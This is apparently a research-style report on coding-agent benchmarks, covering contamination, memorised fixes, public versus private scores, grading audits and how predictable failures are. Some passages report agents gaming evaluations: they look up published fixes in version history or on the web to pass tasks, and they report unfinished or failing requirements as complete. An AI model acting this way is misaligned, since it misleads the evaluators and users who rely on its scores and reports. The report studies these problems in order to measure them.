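Many programmers need changes to code that can't have been in a model's training data, because the code is new or a company keeps it private. Several benchmarks now use such code, and models usually score lower on them than on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs and fixes have been public for years. Contamination, meaning that a model has trained on a test's problems or answers, probably explains some of the difference, but the newer tasks also tend to be larger, vaguer or more strictly graded.

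### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems they audited. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

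The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the rate of faults is probably lower in the whole benchmark than in the audited set. But the 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If nobody could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 score about 96%, so each must have passed at least 60 of the 82. OpenAI may have been too pessimistic, since a model can sometimes guess the name a test expects, but the models probably also remembered some of the original fixes.

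OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the guess that Django might have added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1. This is clearly recall, but the model could have learned it from Django's public release notes without being trained on the benchmark.

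To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The probe had four steps:

1. GPT-5 received a task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different ways to get the model to reveal what it remembered, sometimes supplying the first words of the model's answer.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task that was new.
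4. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini received only the identifier of a Django task and produced the corrected line and its exact line number.

The other two published examples are less conclusive. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix had only deleted that comment and the code below it, so Opus could have learned both from an old copy of Astropy. GPT-5.2 saw part of a bug report about Django's login code and wrote the two lines that the fix had added. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before Django checks whether the username was passed under another name, such as `email`, where they would break some logins.

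OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. Chen and colleagues' recall probe, described earlier, gives a better idea of the scale, since every model it covered recalled part of the fix or tests in more than 18% of the tasks. Neither probe shows how often models use such memories when solving a task. OpenAI also had no comparison group of similar code from outside the benchmark. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) did have one, and found that models reproduced the benchmark's gold patches far more often than matching code from elsewhere.

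### Whether copied code passes more tests

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured copying in the code that agents wrote. In each of 186 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no internet access, and pass every test. Each task recreates a public GitHub project, typically with about 7,400 lines of code, but the specification and tests are new.

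To measure copying, the researchers cut both programs into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated

overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G is the set of runs in the agent's code, counting repeats, and R is the same for the original. If the agent's code has 1,000 runs and 600 of them also appear in the original, the overlap is 60%. An agent that copied a small part of the original and wrote nothing else would score 100%, so a high overlap does not mean that it reproduced the whole project.

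Three Claude models copied much more than most of the other ten. The table compares them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best model. The last column shows how much more often each model solved tasks with over 50% overlap than other tasks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Tasks over 50% overlap | Tasks over 75% overlap | Difference in solve rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
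| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | – |

Copying evidently did not guarantee success, but it may still have helped. Only 25 tasks were over 50%, so chance alone could easily hide or produce a difference of 10 points. The projects a model remembers may also be harder to rebuild than the others, which would hide any benefit.

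GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap did not exceed 15% on any task, yet the model solved nearly as many tasks as the two best Claude models. So a model can do well without reproducing long stretches of the original, though it may still have memorized the project's design.

### SWE-bench Pro's public and private tasks

SWE-bench Pro comes closest to a direct comparison of public and private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, drew its 1,865 tasks from three groups of repositories:

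- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps these tasks to itself.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale obtained from startups. Scale publishes the scores but not the code.

The open-source projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected these licences to discourage AI developers from training on the projects. OpenAI's probe found some contamination in the public set, but much less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word.

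The current public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists them alongside the scores from Scale's private leaderboard. These are the four models that Scale ran in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, on both sets:

| Model | Public set | Private set | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
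| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points for the public scores and 6 for the private ones. Chance could explain Opus's drop but probably not the drops of the other three models. All four models kept 73% to 91% of their public success rate, so most of their success did not depend on having seen the code. They may still have relied on familiar patterns, since startups use the same popular frameworks as everyone else. Neither leaderboard includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

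The gaps between public and private scores are misleading for older models. GPT-5 now scores 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the private set, a difference of 27 points. When Scale AI first compared the two sets, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and the same 14.9% on the private one. Scale acknowledged that its early limits held models back, and later raised the limit from 50 turns to 250 for most public runs. GPT-5's private score apparently still comes from an early run, so the change in limits probably accounts for most of the 27-point gap.

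Agents can also look up a published fix that they don't remember. Hyrax (2026) describes a study by Cursor, the maker of a code editor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the agent had found the fix in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell to 73.0%. Opus could apparently solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had found the fix without looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of similar copying.

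Nobody can find a startup's private fix on the web, so if the agents in Scale's public runs could look up answers, they would have scored higher on public code even if training had made no difference. According to Morph, Scale has not published which versions of the harness it used, so it is unclear how much lookups affected the scores in the table.

### Audits of SWE-bench Pro's grading

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, and retracted the recommendation five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

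Some of the faults make tasks too hard, such as tests that require details missing from the description, while others make them too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the fault engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

Two other audits found many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names the maintainers chose. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 789 attempts in which the tests rejected a reasonable solution 24% of the time. According to Morph, Scale released a checked public version with 642 tasks in September 2026.

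Outsiders can't audit the private tasks in the same way because they can't see the code. If the private tests are stricter than the public ones, they would lower scores even if models handled private code as well as public code. If the private tests are more lenient, the real effect of unfamiliar code could be larger than the gap in the table.

### New tasks in public projects

ExpertCrowd-SWE uses public code but avoids published fixes. Seventeen engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers, wrote its 100 tasks for codebases they knew well. Almost all the tasks require new changes to open-source projects, and most start from versions dated August or September 2026. A typical request is about 150 words long, but the engineer's own solution changes 471 lines.

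Each task has a list of weighted criteria. If there are five, each worth 0.2, and an agent meets four, it normally scores 0.8. But if the unmet criterion is a "blocker", meaning an essential requirement, a cap reduces the score to, say, 0.6. Some tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, and an agent that breaks one scores zero.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. The table shows the results of five of them:

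| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |

Opus 5.5 scores 67% with partial credit for unfinished work and 27% without it. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give no partial credit, so the averages in this table aren't directly comparable with scores on those benchmarks.

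The researchers also chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so the selection partly explains the low scores. The paper's title refers to "unfamiliar codebases", but Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects are public and that models have probably trained on their code. So although the benchmark prevents models from recalling a particular fix, they can still benefit from knowing the project.

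New tasks do not always separate the models this clearly. DeepSWE also uses previously unpublished changes to real projects, but Vrdoljak and colleagues cite scores for Opus 5.5, Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek that are within one point of each other, at about 72%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores span almost 35 points. Novelty alone therefore can't explain why DeepSeek falls so far behind only on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The choice of tasks, the harness and the grading probably matter too.

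### Requirements scattered among colleagues

SWE-CoWork, which Xinping Lei and others published in November 2026, also tests whether agents can find out what they are supposed to build. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark places agents in a simulated company and gives them 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues know different parts of the requirements, and some of them contradict each other.

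The two best models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements they held. Tests failed for 31% of the requirements that agents reported as finished.

The researchers then gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. Their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, so missing information had lowered their scores, but they did not complete more assignments. However, 8% of 101 assignments is only about eight, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in completion. The low completion rate is also weak evidence about unfamiliar code in particular, because an agent could fail in the same way in a project it knew well.

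### A small test on company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from real companies. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some use an outside service to calculate tax for the buyer's address, and some collect none. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent has to find out how the code represents these rules and apply them to every invoice. It can't learn how this company stores its settings from public code, but it can find out by reading the repository.

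Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%. These results are weak evidence because the benchmark has only ten tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times, so Fable succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 27. A model that went from never solving one of the tasks to always solving it would gain ten points.

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Astra beat Fable by 17 points and scored higher on 70 of the 100 tasks. Fable may handle private code better, but the reversal has several other possible explanations. One is that the benchmarks used different harnesses. Real-SWE ran each model in its developer's own harness, Claude Code for Fable and Codex for Astra, while ExpertCrowd-SWE ran both through a single platform. Partial credit does not explain the reversal, since Astra also earned full credit far more often on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

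Chance may have contributed. The margin of error on ExpertCrowd-SWE suggests that the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the average gap over ten such tasks would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. The benchmarks differ by 22 points, which is a lot to attribute to chance alone, but Real-SWE's results are probably noisier because it gives no partial credit. The safest conclusion is that neither ranking is a good guide to which model will do better on another company's code.

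### Separating unfamiliarity from other causes

A model may do worse on private code than on public code because it hasn't seen the private code before. The two sets of tasks also nearly always differ in other ways, some of which can have large effects on the results.

The choice of repositories could also contribute to the difference between public and private scores on SWE-bench Pro. Even within the public set, Scale Labs found that every model scored below 10% on some repositories, while certain models scored above 50% on others. Moving from the 11 public repositories to 18 private ones from startups could therefore easily change the average by several points, even if privacy had no effect. The programming languages may differ as well. On the public set, models often did worse in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python and Go, so the startups' tasks would be harder if they used more JavaScript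 and TypeScript.

Tasks also differ in size. Deng and colleagues report that reference solutions in SWE-bench Pro change 107 lines on average, whereas about a third of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines. A model could therefore do much worse on SWE-bench Pro even if its training data covered both sets of projects equally well.

Grading can have an even larger effect. Ding and colleagues ran their 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark that also asks agents to build whole projects from a specification but grades them with each original project's tests. All the models except Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored near 10%, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 61.2% of the tasks in E2E-SWE. Ding and colleagues suggest that unclear requirements and overly strict tests make many of the older tasks practically unsolvable. Models that remember the original code may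 also have an advantage on tests written for it. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were among the models that copied most in E2E-SWE, but Opus 4.8 copied almost as often and still scored near 10% on NL2Repo-Bench.

Researchers can isolate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. *RealSWE* (2026, unrelated to Real-SWE) rewords tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro as realistic user requests, changing their clarity but not the code. SchrodingerRepo's control on recent tasks disguised the code without changing the tasks.

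Scale could separate two more causes using the held-out results, which it already has but keeps off its public leaderboards. The held-out set resembles the public set and also comes from open-source projects, but nobody has published its tasks as a benchmark. If models score higher on the public set than on the held-out one, they have probably benefited from exposure to the published tasks. If they score about the same on both but lower on the startups' code, something about that code must be harder for them, possibly the languages or the documentation.

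## How far failures can be predicted

A benchmark score predicts fairly well how a model will do on average over similar tasks, but someone giving the model one particular task needs a more specific forecast. The accuracy of that forecast depends on whether the uncertainty comes from variation between runs, harmless changes to the request or uneven ability on tasks that look equally hard.

### Repeated runs of the same task

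On 80 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, none of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit in all five runs. But most of these results were not coin flips, as a count of each model's tasks makes clear:

| Model | Full credit in all five runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 38 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 24 | 75 |
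| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 1 | 8 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 4 | 96 |

If Opus had had the same 26.6% chance of earning full credit on every task, it would have earned it at least once on about 79 tasks, and almost certainly on no task in all five runs. If its results had never varied between runs, it would have earned full credit in all five runs on about 27 tasks and never on the rest. It actually earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9, which is between these two extremes. Astra's results are closer to the second, since it either always or never earned full credit on 79 of the 100 tasks.

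A model's overall score is much steadier than its results on single tasks because the variations on different tasks cancel out. Fable's runs varied the most within a task, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, but its benchmark score was the most stable, with a margin of error from rerunning of 0.4 points. A developer can therefore predict a model's score on the same benchmark very accurately without being able to predict whether a particular run will work.

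These figures may slightly overstate reliability, because Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 of Opus's and 55 of Gemini's. A user would probably count those as failures. But they selected hard tasks, so models presumably succeed more consistently on everyday work.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied 147,002 recorded runs by agents using three open models to see whether an agent's early steps show that a run is going badly. They first measured how strongly results depended on the task, using a statistic that is 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way and about 0 if the task makes no difference. It was between 0.71 and 0.82, so the task mattered far more than luck.

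The researchers then tried to predict, after the first 20,000 tokens, which runs of the same task would succeed. By that point, 88% of the runs in their main collection had already run tests and 33% had edited code. The researchers tried counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained on the transcripts, among other methods. They evaluated these methods by AUC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one. The AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

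Early in a run, their predictor could separate hard tasks from easy ones, but not bad attempts from good ones. Abandoning a run after 20,000 tokens of a 75,000-token budget, for example, leaves 55,000 for a new attempt, which has to explore the repository again. Restarting the runs that the predictor scored lowest solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same share at random, but nearly all of this gain came from leaving runs on easy tasks alone. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at lower cost than either kind of restart in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold that they tested. Clearer signs of a bad attempt may appear later in a run or in the work of stronger models.

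### Small changes to the question

The best recent measurements of how models react to small changes come from a general test, not a programming test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout but need the same skill.

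Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers across the four versions had to be right.

Part of a drop like this is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 3% chance of error on every try would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions. Asking again almost never helped, so its remaining failures depended almost entirely on the question.

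A model's failure on one version of a question did little to predict whether it would fail on the others. For the top 12 models, the share of question families with all 16 answers right was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than it would have been if failures on the four versions had been independent. When one of these models made any mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one version.

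Other models' mistakes were a better predictor of failure. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models rarely failed the other three versions. That variant evidently introduced a difficulty that the researchers could not see, even though they had checked that its logic was unchanged.

These numbers probably don't apply to code. More than half of the questions include an image, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The effect of reasoning is more encouraging for programming, because when Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 67% to 70% on vision families.

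### Forecasts from the features of a task

An outsider can also try to forecast failures from facts about the task, such as how popular a library is. *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 2,397 classes from Java's standard library. It asked models to recommend up to five functions from each class, and counted a recommendation as wrong unless the name, arguments and result type all matched the documentation. MagiCoder, a small open code model, was wrong 84.1% of the time, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, 58.1%.

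The researchers then trained a classifier to spot the wrong recommendations from five inputs:

- how many GitHub repositories used the package that the class belongs to
- how long the function's full name was, including its arguments
- how often the model gave the same recommendation in ten tries
- how probable the model had found its own words
- whether the model answered "yes" when asked if it knew the class

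They reported F1 scores of 0.96 for MagiCoder and 0.88 for ChatGPT. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of real errors that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 58 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the classifier flags 60, of which 52 are wrong. Its precision is 52/60, its recall is 52/58, and its F1 is about 0.88.

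F1 scores can be high just because errors are common. A classifier that flagged every recommendation as wrong would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the error rate. If the published scores treat wrong recommendations as the positive class, this useless classifier would score 0.91 on MagiCoder and 0.73 on ChatGPT. The real classifier scored higher on both, but only slightly higher on MagiCoder.

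The results for a second task are more impressive, although the scores are lower. The models wrote short programs that used a given function, and the classifier predicted which programs would leave out the function, fail to compile or crash. It scored 0.80 for MagiCoder and 0.76 for ChatGPT, whereas flagging every program would have scored about 0.71 and 0.57.

Popularity clearly mattered, since the packages behind ChatGPT's correct recommendations appeared in about 50,000 repositories on average, compared with 17,000 for the wrong ones. But Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept each package's recommendations together when they split the data for training and testing. The classifier may therefore have learned which packages ChatGPT handled badly, and it could do worse on packages that were not in its training data.

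In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate forecasts remain on unfamiliar tasks. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge a question demands. One scale, atypicality, runs from common to unique questions, so it resembles rarity as this report uses the word. The researchers added a measure of how easy each answer is to guess, then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models.

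The predictors had an average AUC of 0.84 on new questions from tasks they had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Forecasting from a model's average score gives an AUC of only 0.50, because every question gets the same forecast. The drop from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. These forecasts are therefore useful, but they are weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where users most need them. The battery included few tasks in which a model acts over many steps, as coding agents do.

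For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method that examiners use for school tests. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and predicts

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1 should succeed about 73% of the time, and one whose ability falls short by 1 should succeed about 27% of the time. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for the model and another for the harness. They estimated the difficulty of new tasks from the description, the repository, the tests and the gold patch. On all four benchmarks they tested, this method predicted success better than assuming an agent would do equally well on every task.

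A benchmark designer has all of that information, but a user with a bug to fix has no gold patch. The patch and tests improved the forecasts, so a user's forecasts will probably be less accurate. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that fixed features of a task predict success, and it also uses the gold patch.

Even the size of the correct patch can be a poor guide to whether an agent will fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes a Django bug, django-15863, that takes a one-line change to fix. Three agents failed to fix it, while an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded with a single edit.

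The formula also assumes that every agent finds the same tasks hard. Under that assumption, an agent that is more likely than another to solve one task must be more likely to solve all of them. But on ExpertCrowd-SWE, the scores of Opus and Astra differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. No single ranking of tasks by difficulty can produce that pattern, so a user can't safely infer from one leading model's success that another will succeed.

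### The model's own signals

A model could also flag answers that are likely to be wrong. These flags are reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Users could then check only the flagged answers.

Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that some signals predict failure much better than others. Asking ChatGPT whether it knew a class was of limited use, since it claimed to know the class for 68% of its correct recommendations and 47% of its wrong ones. The average probability it gave to its own words hardly differed between correct and wrong recommendations, although the classifier made good use of it in combination with the other signals. Repetition was more informative on its own, as a correct recommendation came up in 45% of the ten tries on average and a wrong one in 20%.

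Running a model repeatedly on the same task can warn of a mistake only if its mistakes vary between runs. A model that has learned that timeouts are in seconds may write `corpnet.get(url, timeout=5)` in ten out of ten runs, even if `corpnet` uses a different unit. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's First Exam were similarly consistent across runs. As models become more consistent, agreement between runs may become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

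Current models seldom warn that an answer may be wrong, either. Kelly and colleagues had a language model judge whether wrong answers showed signs of doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the wrong answers examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found fewer signs of doubt in Anthropic's answers (26%), but the order of the companies was the same. Models declined to commit themselves in only 4% of wrong answers.

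Confident wording therefore did not guarantee a right answer on these questions. It is less clear whether a hedged answer is likely to be wrong, because the researchers did not check how often models hedged when they were right. If a model hedges on everything, its hedging does not help users identify wrong answers.

### What people infer from a success

Most users rely on none of these methods and instead judge what a model can do by trying it on a few things. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people form these judgments. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 subjects and trained a small model to predict when people would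 change their minds.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, their revisions followed patterns that work well for judging other people. For example, participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that the same model could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2-70B solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong. The model also correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped in one puzzle, but failed at another with almost the same wording.

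Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the real answers of eight models. They scored each expectation by

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's confidence that it would be right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. When α was 1, expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When it was 99, as for someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it, they fitted GPT-4 worst.

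The paper concludes that more capable models can mislead people into overconfidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence is fairly weak. At the strictest setting, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a small model that scored best. These scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from predicted beliefs. All eight models are very old, and people may have learned to judge models better since 2024. The individual examples of misplaced confidence are more convincing than the ranking.

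A model that correctly writes `requests.get(url, timeout=5)` may still set the timeout incorrectly in `corpnet`. A programmer who sees it succeed with `requests` may conclude that it understands timeouts and will manage `corpnet` as well. This would be a reasonable conclusion about a new colleague, because people who can set a timeout in one library have usually learned that units vary and that they should look them up.

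A language model may have succeeded with Requests because it checks which unit a library uses, or because it reproduced a call that is extremely common in public code. Either would produce the same correct line, so that line isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. The results differ only for `corpnet`, where checking leads to `timeout=5000` and habit leads to `timeout=5`. The programmer would learn nothing more about `corpnet` from a hundred more successes with Requests, but would probably feel much more confident.

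The same problem arises when people judge a model by its failures. Someone who sees a model miscount the mugs in a picture may decide that it can't be trusted with logic puzzles, which current models solve very reliably.

How easy people find a task is also only a partial guide to whether a model will manage it, although people tend to assume that a model can do whatever they find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and others, found that the models tested did better on questions that people found easier, but still made errors on even the easiest ones.

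Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that, among easy tasks, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether models will fail it. Four people attempted the original question in each family. On questions that all four solved, the models averaged 89%, slightly below the 93% they averaged on questions that one person missed. People and models also tended to have opposite strengths across question types. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest areas.

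The researchers had picked questions that models sometimes failed and dropped those that fewer than three people could solve, so the remaining questions varied little in how hard they were for people. Over a wider range, human difficulty seems to matter a good deal. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the estimated difficulty of tasks for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed. A programmer can reasonably expect a model to have more trouble with a two-day job than with a ten-minute one, but human effort is little help in predicting which of two ten-minute jobs the model will get wrong.

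## What the evidence means for relying on coding assistants

Nobody can yet reliably predict which of two similar tasks a coding assistant will get wrong, so users have to decide what to check and when. The evidence supports some fairly specific advice, although few of the studies measured how common similar code was in the model's training data.

### How an unnoticed mistake spreads

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested what happens when agents build on their own unchecked work. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade its work on every request, but the agent never sees the results.

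On code that had already passed its tests, the ten agents completed an average of 95% of single requests, but their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of the chains. Much of this difference is arithmetic, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 requests would get them all right only about 36% of the time, even if no mistake affected later work. The agents did better than 36% partly because failures clustered in the same chains and partly because they repaired some mistakes before the end.

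Success on individual requests is a better measure of the damage. Within the chains, agents completed 66% to 84% of requests, depending on the model. Averaged over the ten models, requests failed about 7% of the time when no earlier request was still failing, 12% with one failing, 18% with two, and 26% with three or more.

Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta gave the agents the same requests on the developers' own code, where they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Every model did less than 4 points worse on its own verified code than on the developers', so it hardly mattered who had written the code as long as it was correct.

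One mistake with the `corpnet` library can spread to later code. Suppose the first request is for a function that downloads a page, and the agent writes `timeout=5`. Its test replaces the network with a stand-in that responds instantly, so the test passes and the agent reports that it has finished. The second request is for retries after failed downloads. Nearly every real download now fails, so the new code retries nearly all of them. The third request is for an alert when too many downloads fail. The alert goes off constantly, so someone raises its threshold. Three pieces of code now depend on the wrong timeout, and anyone who investigates will probably start with the alert.

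The agents in BOBA-Bench rarely found such mistakes later. They repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests, depending on the model. Writing their own tests barely lowered their chance of missing a mistake. For all but one of the models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request.

Asking a second agent to review the work did not help much. When ten models judged whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. An agent had already submitted each of the wrong programs as finished, so their errors were probably harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

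Very limited outside feedback helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Gains across the ten models ranged from 1 to 22 points, and for three models the gain could have been due to chance. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it would have on verified code. But the agents were repairing code without knowing what was wrong with it, and the share of chains in which they broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 points.

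BOBA-Bench matters for rare patterns because they are a likely place for the first mistake in a chain of requests, and that mistake can then cause failures on later, ordinary requests. The benchmark does not compare familiar and rare patterns. Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word but did not complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorised, although the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate benefit.

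### Felt speed and measured speed

People are not very good at judging how much an assistant is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects. They had worked on those projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers thought it had cut the time by about 20%.

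The trial did not measure the cause. One plausible reason is that the developers had to correct a lot of nearly usable code because it did not follow the many conventions that long-standing contributors to mature projects know.

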